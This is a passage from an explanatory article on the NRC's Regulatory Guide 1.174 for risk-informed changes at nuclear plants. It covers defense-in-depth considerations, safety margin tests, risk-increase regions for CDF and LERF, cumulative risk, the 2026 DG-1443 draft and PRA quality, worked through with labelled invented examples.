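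Since both sides could find support in the guide, Apostolakis proposed that the staff rewrite it "using precise language" so that everyone would interpret and apply the philosophy consistently. The Commission told the staff to do this and repeated the instruction in 2016. The staff took almost seven years to finish. Revision 2, issued two months after the vote, kept the old list, and the 2012 draft had only three layers and five factors, with the barriers treated separately.

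Revision 3 largely reflects the majority's view. The NRC removed the line about independence and instead asks licensees to maintain multiple barriers. It describes their complete independence as a goal that may not be achievable in every scenario, and gives the pressure credit as one example. A new dependency between barriers fails the test only if it significantly increases the likelihood of failure, but the revision doesn't settle how much dependency is too much.

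### What the industry objected to

The NRC published a new draft in April 2017 and received comments from the Nuclear Energy Institute and three companies. It answered them in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*.

The institute thought calling the seven items "factors" was too prescriptive. The Commission had said in 2016 that the agency should not develop a formal definition of defense in depth or criteria for when a plant had enough. The NRC changed the word to "considerations." The institute also wanted to delete the seventh item because nobody had defined the "intent" of each design criterion and the regulations already covered the criteria. The NRC refused, saying that meeting a criterion's intent is separate from complying with the regulations.

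The institute also asked whether several small impacts could add up to a significant one. The NRC replied that they could, and revised the text. Under the new wording, a change passes if it has no significant impact on any single consideration "or there is not a significant impact collectively across all seven considerations." The NRC presumably meant "and" instead of "or," because read literally, the sentence allows a change with seven small impacts to pass even if together they are significant.

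Southern Nuclear, which operates several plants, reported that NRC technical reviewers were blocking longer repair times, even when the request was risk-informed, because they disagreed with how much redundancy was left during the repair. It proposed stating that a plant need not be able to survive a further single failure during a brief repair if the requested time met the risk criteria. The NRC declined to add this much detail and said the new guidance was enough to resolve the inconsistency. The same question came up in the Palo Verde diesel generator decision, which a later section covers.

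Southern Nuclear also wanted licensees to be able to offset a weaker defense against common-cause failure by reducing the plant's total risk in other ways, such as making the initiating event less frequent. The NRC refused because lower total risk does not defend against a common cause. If a bad batch of fuel can stop both diesel generators, a more reliable grid reduces how often the plant needs them, but the fuel can still stop both when they are needed.

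### Fixed structure or remedy for uncertainty

Critics have complained since soon after the guide was issued that reviewers invoke defense in depth to block sensible changes. In May 1999, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999) warned the NRC's chairman about "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*. It gave four cases in which concerns about defense in depth had held up changes or made them too conservative, including new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and requirements for digital control systems.

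The committee attached a paper by J. N. Sorensen, Apostolakis, Thomas Kress and Dana Powers that traced the problem to two different ideas of what defense in depth is. Apostolakis was then a member of the committee. Twelve years later, as a commissioner, he voted against its position.

Structuralists think that defense in depth is built into the regulations and the design of the plant. They work out what is needed by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" On this view, the plant must have a containment and an emergency plan, however unlikely anyone is to need them. Regulators had always applied defense in depth this way. Sorensen and colleagues thought the approach had served safety well but, as deterministic rules usually do, had imposed some excessive burdens and missed some accidents.

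Rationalists treat defense in depth as compensation for uncertainty. They first set numerical risk limits, then use a PRA to show that the plant meets them, and finally add protection for whatever the PRA omits or estimates poorly, with more protection where the uncertainty is greater. In the committee's example, analysts have to guess what fraction of fires would be large enough, and in the wrong place, to damage the cables of two backup systems, so strict fire prevention rules make sense where a fire could damage both. PRAs at the time ignored smoke, so the committee thought the NRC might require barriers against it.

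On this view, some facilities may need little defense in depth. According to an NRC meeting record, Powers opposed imposing it generally on companies that use nuclear materials outside reactors. In many cases these companies have plenty of operating experience, the possible harm is easy to bound, and severe accidents develop slowly.

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise that applied the structuralist view to the main layers and the rationalist view to the details below them. They expected the rationalist view to prevail once PRA could model most of what mattered. The committee's letter acknowledged that if the NRC applied the rationalist view even to the main layers, a plant might conceivably meet its LERF limit without a containment.

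Revision 3 is close to this compromise. It is structuralist about the four layers, which a licensee must keep regardless of their calculated value. It is also structuralist about common-cause failure and the design criteria, where the licensee must preserve particular protections and can't offer a lower total risk instead. It is more rationalist about redundancy, which only has to be proportionate to the frequency and consequences of the accidents it guards against, including the uncertainty in both. The consideration on human error is also more rationalist, because it depends on how likely mistakes are and how reliably staff can perform new actions.

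The other two considerations each combine a general principle with a judgment about risk. The NRC prefers equipment to procedures, but it relaxes this preference for conditions that are rare or brief. The plant must keep several barriers, but the licensee can judge a dependency between them by its effect on the likelihood of failure.

The rationalist view explains why and when a protection is necessary, but someone has to estimate the uncertainty first. Analysts can do that for fires, where they know which part of the model is guesswork, and even for smoke, where they know what is missing. They can't estimate the uncertainty from a failure that nobody has imagined, so a structuralist rule at the top is sensible, even though it will sometimes preserve equipment that turns out to be unnecessary.

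### The safety margin test

Principle 3 receives a few short paragraphs in the guide, compared with about ten pages for defense in depth. The test has two parts:

1. The plant meets the applicable engineering codes and standards, or alternatives that the NRC has approved.
2. The plant meets the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, or the licensee proposes revised criteria that leave enough margin for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

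An acceptance criterion is a limit that the calculated conditions in an accident must not exceed. For example, 10 CFR 50.46 requires the hottest part of the fuel cladding to stay at or below 2,200 °F after a pipe break. At higher temperatures the zirconium in the cladding reacts rapidly with steam, which produces more heat and makes the metal brittle.

Suppose a licensee wants to raise its reactor's power, which would increase its best estimate of the peak temperature after a pipe break from 1,850 to 2,000 °F. The licensee adds 150 °F to cover uncertainty about things like the flow of cooling water. The third row shows the result if poorer data required it to add 250 °F instead. All the temperatures except the limit are invented.

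| Case | Best estimate | Allowance for uncertainty | Upper estimate | Distance below 2,200 °F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,850 °F | 150 °F | 2,000 °F | 200 °F |
| After the change | 2,000 °F | 150 °F | 2,150 °F | 50 °F |
| After the change, with poorer data | 2,000 °F | 250 °F | 2,250 °F | −50 °F |

The best estimate is the same in both cases, but the change passes only with good data. Even then, it uses up three-quarters of the distance between the upper estimate and the limit. This is allowed because the licensee compares the result with the limit, not with the plant's previous margin. The test for defense in depth, by contrast, concerns how much a layer weakens compared with today.

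The licensee could not pass the third case by proposing a limit of 2,300 °F, because a regulation sets the limit at 2,200 °F and exceeding it would require an exemption under Principle 1. The option to revise a criterion is useful mainly for limits that appear only in the plant's own safety analysis.

The example also shows why the NRC treats margin separately from risk. Analysts commonly classify each accident sequence in a PRA as success or core damage, depending on whether it exceeds a temperature limit. Sequences that peak at 1,850 °F and 2,000 °F both count as successes, so the change could use up much of the margin while ΔCDF stayed at zero.

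The limit itself can also be wrong. In 2014 the NRC proposed new criteria for emergency cooling after research found previously unknown ways that zirconium cladding can become brittle during a pipe-break accident. Licensees would have to account for hydrogen absorbed by the metal, among other things. A plant that had passed with 50 °F to spare would have had less protection than its calculation showed. A plant with 200 °F to spare would have been better able to tolerate the error in the limit, but the two-part test gives it no credit for the extra margin.

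### How much is significant?

Under these two principles, a change must not "significantly" weaken a layer of defense and must leave "sufficient" safety margin, but the NRC does not define either word numerically. The margin test refers to codes and limits, but the test for layers relies on another undefined term. The NRC considers a reduction significant if the layer no longer provides "an acceptable level of defense." This explanation could make the test more lenient, because a layer might become much weaker and still be acceptable.

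Kress had asked for a firmer test of defense in depth before the Commission ordered any rewrite. In an NRC transcript from January 2000, he told colleagues that to benefit from risk-informed regulation "we have to be able to say how much of it is enough." In 1999 the committee had proposed limiting the uncertainty in LERF as well as LERF itself. A design that exceeded the uncertainty limit would need either more defense in depth, such as a better containment, or a lower LERF. But the committee admitted that setting the limit would take considerable judgment, especially for uncertainties that the PRA did not quantify.

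The best reply to the objection is that a numerical threshold for "significant" would defeat the purpose of defense in depth, which is there partly for failures that nobody can assign a probability to. The threshold would have to use the probabilities that analysts do have. Sorensen and colleagues concluded that both views depend on knowledgeable people discussing the risks and agreeing on what is enough. The industry was also inconsistent on this, since the Nuclear Energy Institute complained in the same set of comments that the draft was too prescriptive and that part of it was too subjective.

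This reply justifies leaving out a number, but not leaving out examples. The 2012 draft included thirteen examples, which would have shown licensees and reviewers roughly where the limit was without setting an exact one. The NRC probably made a mistake in dropping them from the final guide, since the Commission had ordered the rewrite so that people would interpret the guide consistently.

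## Calculating the risk increase and comparing it with the limits

Principle 4 allows only small increases in risk. To show that a change meets it, the licensee calculates ΔCDF and ΔLERF and compares them with numerical limits. In Revision 3, the NRC divides increases into three regions:

| Region | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III (very small) | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total CDF or LERF |
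| II (small) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the licensee can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ for CDF, or 10⁻⁵ for LERF |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

At the earlier example plant, the longer diesel repairs (a ΔCDF of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶) fall in Region II, while removing the steam-driven pump (a ΔCDF of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵) falls far into Region I. A change that clearly reduces CDF or LERF satisfies the principle for that measure.

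A change has to meet the limits for both CDF and LERF. The LERF limits are ten times lower, so they are stricter when more than 10% of the added core-damage accidents would cause a large early release. Suppose a change adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ core-damage accidents per year, all starting with a ruptured steam generator tube. This increase in CDF is very small, but radioactive material can escape through the broken tube and bypass the containment. If every one of these accidents caused a large early release, ΔLERF would also be 9 × 10⁻⁷, near the top of Region II.

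A plant with a total CDF above 10⁻⁴ can't get a Region II increase, but it can still get a very small increase in Region III. If the total seems considerably above 10⁻⁴, the NRC expects the licensee to concentrate on reducing it, and the licensee may have to explain why it should not do so. Since a Region III request doesn't have to include a calculated total CDF, the NRC may have to rely on other signs that the total is high, such as a partial analysis that already gives a CDF above 10⁻⁴ or a history of problems at the plant.

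The limits are meant for an analysis that covers every hazard and operating condition, including shutdown. LERF is of little use during parts of a shutdown when the containment is open, so the licensee may hold total CDF to a stricter limit instead, such as 10⁻⁵. This has much the same effect as the usual LERF limit, because almost any core damage could cause a release while the containment is open.

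### Where the limits on total risk come from

A plant that stays below 10⁻⁴ for CDF and 10⁻⁵ for LERF should generally meet the 1986 safety goals. The arithmetic is in an appendix to NUREG-1860, the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure*, published in December 2007. For each goal, the analysts multiplied the frequency of an accident by the chance that it would kill an average person living nearby:

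| | Early death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Safety goal (0.1% of that risk) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| People considered | Those within 1 mile | Those within 10 miles |
| Chance of death if the accident happens | 3 × 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Limit on accident frequency | LERF of 10⁻⁵ | CDF of 10⁻⁴ |
| Resulting yearly risk | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
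| Share of the goal | 60% | 20% |

The chances of death come from a 1990 study of the Surry plant in Virginia. The analysts took high values for accidents that start inside the plant, and assumed that a single worst-case accident accounts for all the risk. For early deaths, they assumed that a large hole opens in the containment and the release begins before people can evacuate. For cancer deaths, they assumed that people evacuate in time to avoid early deaths, but that every core-damage accident happens with the containment open.

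Under these assumptions, a plant could have a LERF of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and still meet the goals. The limits are round numbers below these values, so the calculation shows that they are low enough but does not derive them.

The limits and the goals are only loosely linked, in both directions. Most accidents would do less harm than the worst case, so a plant could exceed either limit and still meet the goals. The NRC analysts called the cancer probabilities very uncertain and deliberately chose a high one. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Risk Metrics*, a summary page from a group that works on advanced reactor policy, refers to "significant conservatisms and assumptions" in the limits.

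On the other hand, both probabilities come from one plant, and the NRC applies the limits to each reactor separately. At a site with three reactors, all at the LERF limit, a neighbor's risk of early death could be 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year, almost twice the goal for one reactor.

The goals also leave out some harms. They limit the risk to an average individual, so a plant near a city has the same limits as one surrounded by farmland, even though an accident near the city could kill far more people. The analysts in the 2007 study considered whether the same level of safety would also protect the environment but reached no conclusion.

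The limits on increases are a tenth and a hundredth of the limits on totals. On the same worst-case assumptions, the largest Region II increase in CDF would add 4 × 10⁻⁸ per year to a neighbor's risk of fatal cancer, which is 2% of the goal. The largest Region II increase in LERF would add 6% of the risk allowed by the goal for early deaths. Most people would probably call these percentages small, but choosing 2% instead of 1% or 5% is a matter of judgment.

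### Why the NRC uses mean values

Analysts don't know exactly how often each pump or generator fails, so they give each failure rate a range of possible values with a probability for each. The PRA then produces a range of values for ΔCDF. The NRC compares the mean of this range with the limits because it based the limits on its safety goals, which concern a person's overall chance of dying in a year. To get an overall chance from several possible accident rates, analysts have to weight each rate by its probability and add the results, which gives the mean.

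Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that a change adds 10⁻⁶ core-damage accidents per year and a 10% chance that it adds 3 × 10⁻⁵. The most likely value is at the edge of Region III, but the mean is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is in Region II. About three-quarters of the mean comes from the less likely value, and the licensee would ignore that value if it used only the most likely one.

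Another advantage of means is that analysts can add them. If fires contribute a mean of 10⁻⁵ to CDF and earthquakes contribute 5 × 10⁻⁶, the two together contribute 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the pessimistic ends of the two ranges would exaggerate the risk, since both are unlikely to be correct at once.

Multiplying means can give too low a result, though, when two components share the same uncertain failure rate. Suppose a plant's two diesels are the same model, and analysts think the model fails either 1% or 9% of the time, with equal probability. The mean is 5%, so multiplying the means gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. But both diesels have the same failure rate, so the chance that both fail is either 0.01% or 0.81%, and the correct mean is 0.41%. The licensee may ignore this effect only if it can show that the effect is unimportant to the decision.

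The main disadvantage of a mean is that it hides the width of the range. In the example with a mean of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, the true increase still has a 10% chance of being three times the Region I boundary.

### Why the boundaries are blurred

The NRC describes the lines between the regions as "intentionally blurry." A PRA is too approximate to distinguish an increase of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ from one of 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, and the NRC also wants to keep its discretion. Shading on the guide's charts shows that reviews become more intensive as an estimate approaches a boundary.

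A licensee can argue that the NRC should treat a Region I change as if it were in Region II, or a Region II change as if it were in Region III, by pointing to pessimistic parts of the calculation or to benefits that the PRA leaves out. For example, if mechanics overhaul a diesel generator while the reactor is running, the generator will be available during the next shutdown, but a PRA that covers only power operation does not count this benefit. The licensee should also look for harms that the PRA leaves out, such as more work for the operators.

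If an estimate is close to a limit or slightly above it, the NRC expects more information. The licensee should explain which accidents contribute most and how realistic the estimates for those accidents are. It should also describe the combined effect of earlier changes, the plant's inspection findings, the benefit of the change, and whether a version with a smaller risk increase would be practical. This last question is similar to one that NRC staff objected to asking in the dispute over containment pressure, which was whether a licensee could have reached its goal another way.

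Some NRC-approved programs let licensees approve changes themselves, and in those cases the limits are firm. A licensee whose estimate exceeds a limit can't decide on its own that the excess is acceptable, but it may send the case to the NRC.

Blurred boundaries make decisions less predictable, which is a disadvantage for a licensee that has to pay for the analysis before it knows the outcome. But a sharp boundary would give the licensee a strong reason to adjust its assumptions until 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ became 0.95 × 10⁻⁵. The licensee gains much less from this adjustment if both values lead to an intensive review.

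### Calculating the effect of a longer diesel repair

This example uses a second invented plant, which is less dependent on its diesels than the earlier one. Its total CDF is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Five percent of its core-damage accidents cause a large early release, so its LERF is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The licensee wants to extend the repair limit for a diesel from 3 days to 14. It expects a diesel to be out of service for ten more days per year as a result.

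1. The analysts mark one diesel as unavailable in the PRA and recalculate. CDF rises by 9 × 10⁻⁵, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, so the plant has four times its usual risk during a repair.
2. The higher risk lasts for ten extra days a year. ΔCDF is therefore 9 × 10⁻⁵ × 10/365 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is in Region II.
3. In Region II the total matters. The new CDF is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, well below 10⁻⁴.
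4. The analysts repeat the calculation for LERF, which rises by 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year during a repair. ΔLERF is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 10/365 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, just inside Region II. The new LERF is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵.

The change passes both tests. CDF does exceed 10⁻⁴ during a repair, but the limit applies to the average over the year.

The result depends heavily on the forecast of ten extra days. Four extra days would put the change in Region III, and 41 would put it in Region I. The 14-day limit alone does not prevent 41 extra days, because it restricts the length of each repair but not the number of repairs in a year.

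### The risk of a single outage

Because a yearly average can hide a short period of high risk, the NRC has a companion guide, Regulatory Guide 1.177, for changes to repair times and test intervals in the technical specifications. Under this guide, the licensee also calculates how much one outage adds to the probability of an accident. The NRC announced the guide's second revision in January 2021 in *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).

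For a permanent change, a single outage should add less than 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage and less than 10⁻⁷ to the probability of a large early release. For a one-time extension, the limits are ten times higher if the licensee takes effective compensatory measures.

In the example, a 14-day repair adds 9 × 10⁻⁵ × 14/365 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of a large early release. Both increases exceed the limits for a permanent change, although the same change passed the yearly tests. The longest repair that would meet both limits is four days, one day more than the plant is now allowed. A one-time 14-day repair could pass with compensatory measures.

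To get the permanent change, the licensee would have to reduce the risk during each repair. Suppose it brings in a temporary generator that would prevent 80% of the added accidents. CDF would rise by only 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year during a repair, and a 14-day outage would add 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of core damage. ΔCDF would fall to 4.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is in Region III. The release estimates would also fall below their limits. The licensee should include the generator in its PRA if it relies on it to meet the limits.

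### If the estimate is three times too low

A licensee should also check whether its conclusion holds under different assumptions. The NRC expects it to test only reasonable alternatives, meaning those that specialists broadly accept and that have at least as sound a technical basis as the assumption in the PRA. The change should generally stay in the same region under these alternatives. If it doesn't, the licensee can use the results to choose compensatory measures or closer monitoring.

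A cruder test is to multiply the increase by three. This table does so for the repair without a temporary generator:

| Measure | Estimate | Tripled | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCDF per year | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Region II ends at 10⁻⁵ |
| ΔLERF per year | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Region II ends at 10⁻⁶ |
| Core damage probability added by one outage | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ permanent, 10⁻⁵ one-time |
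| Large early release probability added by one outage | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ permanent, 10⁻⁶ one-time |

The yearly increases stay in Region II, but the core damage probability from one outage now slightly exceeds even the one-time limit. If the true base CDF were also three times the estimate, the new total would be 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, barely within the Region II limit.

The temporary generator lowers the risk, but not enough for the permanent change to pass this test. Tripling the estimate for one outage with the generator gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, about twice the permanent limit. To pass, the licensee would need a shorter repair, a more reliable generator, or evidence that the true risk could not be three times its estimate.

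### Small increases that add up

After the diesel change, the licensee might ask for longer repair times for a cooling pump, a battery and other equipment. Five changes that each add 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the CDF would add about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ together, which would put a combined request in Region I. If the licensee submits them one at a time, each falls in Region II, and the plant ends up with a CDF of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, still less than half the limit on the total. So the licensee can get more by splitting its requests.

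Region III leaves even more room for small increases to add up. About 78 changes of 9 × 10⁻⁷ each would raise this plant's CDF from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and the licensee would not have to calculate total CDF for any of them. A single plant is unlikely to need that many. But reaching 10⁻⁴ would not automatically rule out further increases, because a plant slightly above it can still get very small ones.

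Changes can also add more risk together than the sum of their separate estimates. In the earlier event tree, suppose the licensee wants longer repairs for the steam-driven pump as well as the diesels, and the pump's chance of failure rises from 10% to 15%:

| Change | CDF per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| Longer diesel repairs | 3.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Longer pump repairs | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 × 10⁻⁵ |
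| Both | 3.84 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ |

The separate increases add up to 0.96 × 10⁻⁵, just inside Region II, but the actual increase is in Region I. The plant needs the pump when the diesels fail, so making both less reliable raises the risk by more than the sum of the separate increases.

The limits also apply to each reactor separately, with no limit for the country as a whole. If all 93 units operating in early 2022 had a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁵, we would expect a core-damage accident about once every 360 years. If every unit's CDF rose to 10⁻⁴, we would expect one about every 110 years.

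### Whether tracking closes the gap

The NRC deals with accumulated risk mainly by having licensees track it. Ideally, the PRA for a new request already includes the effects of past changes. If the PRA does not yet include some changes submitted to the NRC for approval, the licensee should list them with the new request. For each change, it should give ΔCDF and ΔLERF, the equipment affected, any qualitative arguments and compensatory measures, and a summary of monitoring results where these apply. It can also list past changes that reduced risk.

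This closes part of the gap. An up-to-date PRA shows interactions like the one between the diesels and the pump, and the licensee must compare its current total with the limit before it can get a Region II increase. Because the regions are not binding, a reviewer who notices a series of increases can also ask for more information or object.

The guide has no limit on the sum of past increases. Once the licensee adds a change to its PRA, the change becomes part of the base risk and no longer has to be listed, so the licensee measures the next increase from that higher level. The NRC expects an account of all previous changes when an estimate approaches a limit, so a licensee whose requests all fall in the middle of Region II may never have to provide one.

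The best argument against a cumulative limit is that the public is exposed to a plant's total risk, regardless of how many changes led to it. A plant with a CDF of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year after five relaxations has a lower estimated risk than a plant at 8 × 10⁻⁵ with none. But each relaxation can remove some protection against unforeseen hazards without changing the estimated CDF, so five small relaxations may weaken a plant more than the estimate shows.

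A cumulative limit could not be based on comparing old and new PRA totals. If better data reduced the plant's estimated CDF from 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, all five increases would seem to disappear although nothing at the plant had changed. The licensee could avoid this by running its current PRA twice, once for the plant as it is and once with every past relaxation reversed. The difference would be the cumulative increase, including interactions among the relaxations. The NRC does not require this calculation, but the licensee's records should already contain most of the necessary information.

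### The 2026 draft guide on other risk metrics

CDF and LERF were designed for water-cooled reactors with solid fuel. Some new reactors would use fuel dissolved in molten salt, for which "core damage" has no obvious meaning. Even new water-cooled plants use somewhat different measures at the design stage, including the frequency of all large releases, early or late. They switch to CDF and LERF by the time they first load fuel.

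The commissioners had once reaffirmed that the existing safety goals and the metrics in Regulatory Guide 1.174 were sufficient for new plants, according to an NRC document on 10 CFR Part 53, the agency's newer licensing rules. The agency took a different approach in those rules, which are meant to work for any reactor technology.

*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes rules that NRC staff began drafting in 2020, which would have required applicants to show directly that their plants met the health goals. White, who works for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, objected that this would effectively force every applicant to produce a detailed PRA and would rule out other methods. The commissioners rejected the requirement. Commissioner Wright voted to let applicants propose their own metric, which could be the health goals, CDF, LERF, the frequency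 of large releases, or something new that the applicant could justify.

The Part 53 text quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026) requires "comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy associated risk performance objectives." The objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and provide an appropriate level of safety. CDF is one such metric in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and 10⁻⁴ is its objective.

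On August 14, 2026, the NRC issued DG-1443, a draft guide on acceptable ways to develop these metrics and objectives. The notice announcing it, *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), invited comments until September 21. On September 8, the NRC still listed the guide as a draft, with 1.263 as its future number. Under the approach Wright described, a water-cooled plant could keep CDF and LERF, perhaps alongside another measure, while a molten-salt reactor could replace them with the health goals or a measure of releases.

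DG-1443 is a separate guide, so it does not change the limits for existing plants. The NRC has also drafted Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.174 (DG-1394) to accompany a different proposed rule on reactor licensing, according to the NRC's analysis of that rule.

The new approach gives risk metrics more legal weight. White points out that the NRC previously used them to inform its decisions, not as licensing requirements. Letting applicants choose the metric should suit unusual designs better, but it could bring back a problem White describes from the early days of reactor licensing, when case-by-case decisions were flexible but hard to predict. A guide listing several metrics the NRC has already accepted would reduce this problem.

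Later changes to these plants would also be harder to judge, because an increase of 10⁻⁶ in CDF has no direct equivalent in a metric based on releases or deaths. One solution would be to keep the present proportions, with a very small increase below 1% of the objective and a small one below 10%. For a plant that used the early-death goal of 5 × 10⁻⁷ directly, the two boundaries would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

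## Judging whether the risk model can be trusted

The limits on ΔCDF and ΔLERF are useful only if the licensee's estimates are roughly right. Before relying on a PRA, NRC staff therefore consider four things about it. The examples in this table concern the request for longer diesel repairs:

| Aspect | What the staff ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the PRA cover the hazards and operating conditions that matter? | Storms and earthquakes that cut off the grid, as well as ordinary grid failures |
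| Technical elements | Did the analysts carry out every standard step correctly? | Estimating how often the crew fails to restore power in time |
| Level of detail | Can the model show the effect of the change? | Separate entries for each diesel, and for the fuel and cooling water they share |
| Match with the plant | Does the model describe the plant as it is built and operated now? | The diesels' current failure record and repair times |

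How good the PRA has to be depends on how much the licensee relies on it to justify the change. Suppose one licensee calculates a ΔCDF of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and another calculates 8 × 10⁻⁶. If both estimates are ten times too low, the first change is still in Region III, but the second is far into Region I. The second licensee therefore needs a much better model. The NRC requires less of the PRA when a change reduces risk, when the justification rests mostly on traditional engineering arguments, or when compensatory measures clearly keep the increase very small.

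A licensee can sometimes leave a hazard out of its PRA and argue qualitatively that the hazard would not affect the decision. Under the commissioners' policy since 2004, if the hazard would affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a PRA standard for it, the licensee should use a PRA that meets that standard.

### Standards and peer review

The detailed tests are in a companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.200. In the current version, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses, with some exceptions, a 2009 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS).

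The standard has detailed requirements for each technical element. The seven elements for core damage are identifying the events that could start an accident, deciding how much equipment is enough to stop each one, laying out the possible sequences, modeling the systems, estimating failure rates, estimating human error, and calculating the result.

Many of the requirements come in several levels, called capability categories. A higher category requires more detail, more realism and more plant-specific information. For example, industry-wide failure rates might be enough for a low category, while a higher one requires the plant's own records on its most important equipment. The NRC expects Category II, which represents current good practice, to be enough for most requests.

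Independent analysts then compare the PRA with the standard in a peer review and record its strengths and weaknesses. They might find that the model leaves out the chance that contaminated fuel stops both diesels. The licensee has to resolve such findings or show that they don't matter for its request. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, the industry's peer review guidance also covers how to close a finding. NRC staff can then skip an in-depth review of the whole PRA and focus on its key assumptions and the peer reviewers' relevant concerns.

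The 2020 revision gave peer reviewers a larger role. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff presentation *RG 1.200, Revision 3* (2020) explains that, in one program that lets licensees set their own repair times, the NRC had required its prior approval for PRA methods outside approved boundaries. The revision allowed peer reviews to clear newly developed methods instead.

Peer review saves the NRC a great deal of work, but reviewers check whether the analysts followed accepted practice, so they are unlikely to catch an error that is part of that practice. The industry also developed the review process, and its reviewers have mostly learned the same methods as the analysts.

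### Three kinds of uncertainty

Even an acceptable PRA is uncertain. The NRC distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty in the model's inputs, such as how often a pump fails to start. It is the easiest kind to handle, because the mean values described earlier account for it and more operating data reduces it.

Model uncertainty arises when specialists disagree about how to model something, such as human error, common-cause failure, or leaks from reactor coolant pump seals that have lost cooling. Besides testing alternative assumptions one at a time, analysts can calculate the result under each competing model and weight it by how plausible they find that model, as they do for earthquake hazards.

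Analysts often adopt a consensus model, which has a published, peer-reviewed basis and is widely used in the field. This makes reviews more consistent. But if a consensus model is wrong, the probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of many plants will have the same error, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

Completeness uncertainty comes from what the PRA leaves out. Some omissions are fixable because methods exist for analyzing them, but the licensee hasn't applied them. The licensee can extend the PRA, accept a stricter limit, or show that the change doesn't affect the missing part. It can also redesign the change. For instance, if its PRA covers only power operation, it could agree not to use the longer diesel repair time during shutdown.

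Nobody has a method for modeling some other omissions. The NRC gives the example of organizational performance, whose effect on risk "cannot now be explicitly assessed." This is a serious gap, because bad management can weaken many protections at once. Mechanics may rush the work on both backup diesel generators, operators may get less training, and engineers may put off investigating a leak. Analysts would normally model these as separate failures, at rates based on past experience, and so miss that bad management caused them all.

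The gap also affects some changes more than others. A licensee that replaces equipment with a procedure depends more on how well the plant is run, which the PRA can't measure.

### Adding a cautious estimate to a realistic one

Some parts of a PRA are more realistic than others. Analysts usually study fires in stages, for example. They may begin by assuming that a fire in a room destroys everything there, then do detailed work only on the rooms that still look important. The estimates for the other rooms stay pessimistic.

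Adding pessimistic risk estimates to a realistic one for pipe breaks and equipment failures can distort the decision. Suppose a plant has a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁵ from internal events and a pessimistic estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ from fires. The total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ rules out a Region II increase. If a realistic estimate for fires were 2 × 10⁻⁵, the total would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit. The pessimistic estimate also makes equipment that helps in fires look more important than it is, and other equipment look less important.

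A cautious estimate of total risk can even make an increase look too small. Suppose a fire breaks out in a certain room once in 1,000 years. Core damage follows 0.5% of the time if a backup pump works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The analysts assume that the fire always destroys the pump, when in reality it does so one time in ten:

| | Analysts' model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| CDF from this fire | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ |
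| Increase if longer repairs keep the pump out of service for another 10% of the year | 0 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The model overstates the fire's risk fivefold, but it shows no increase from the longer repairs because the analysts already assumed that the pump is lost. The true increase is in Region II.

The NRC still allows licensees to add the estimates if they explain how realistic each important part is, but it has not solved the underlying problem. In fall 2025 it held a two-day workshop on making PRAs more realistic (announced in Nuclear News, *NRC to hold workshop on improving realism in probabilistic risk assessment*, 2025).

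### The Union of Concerned Scientists' criticism

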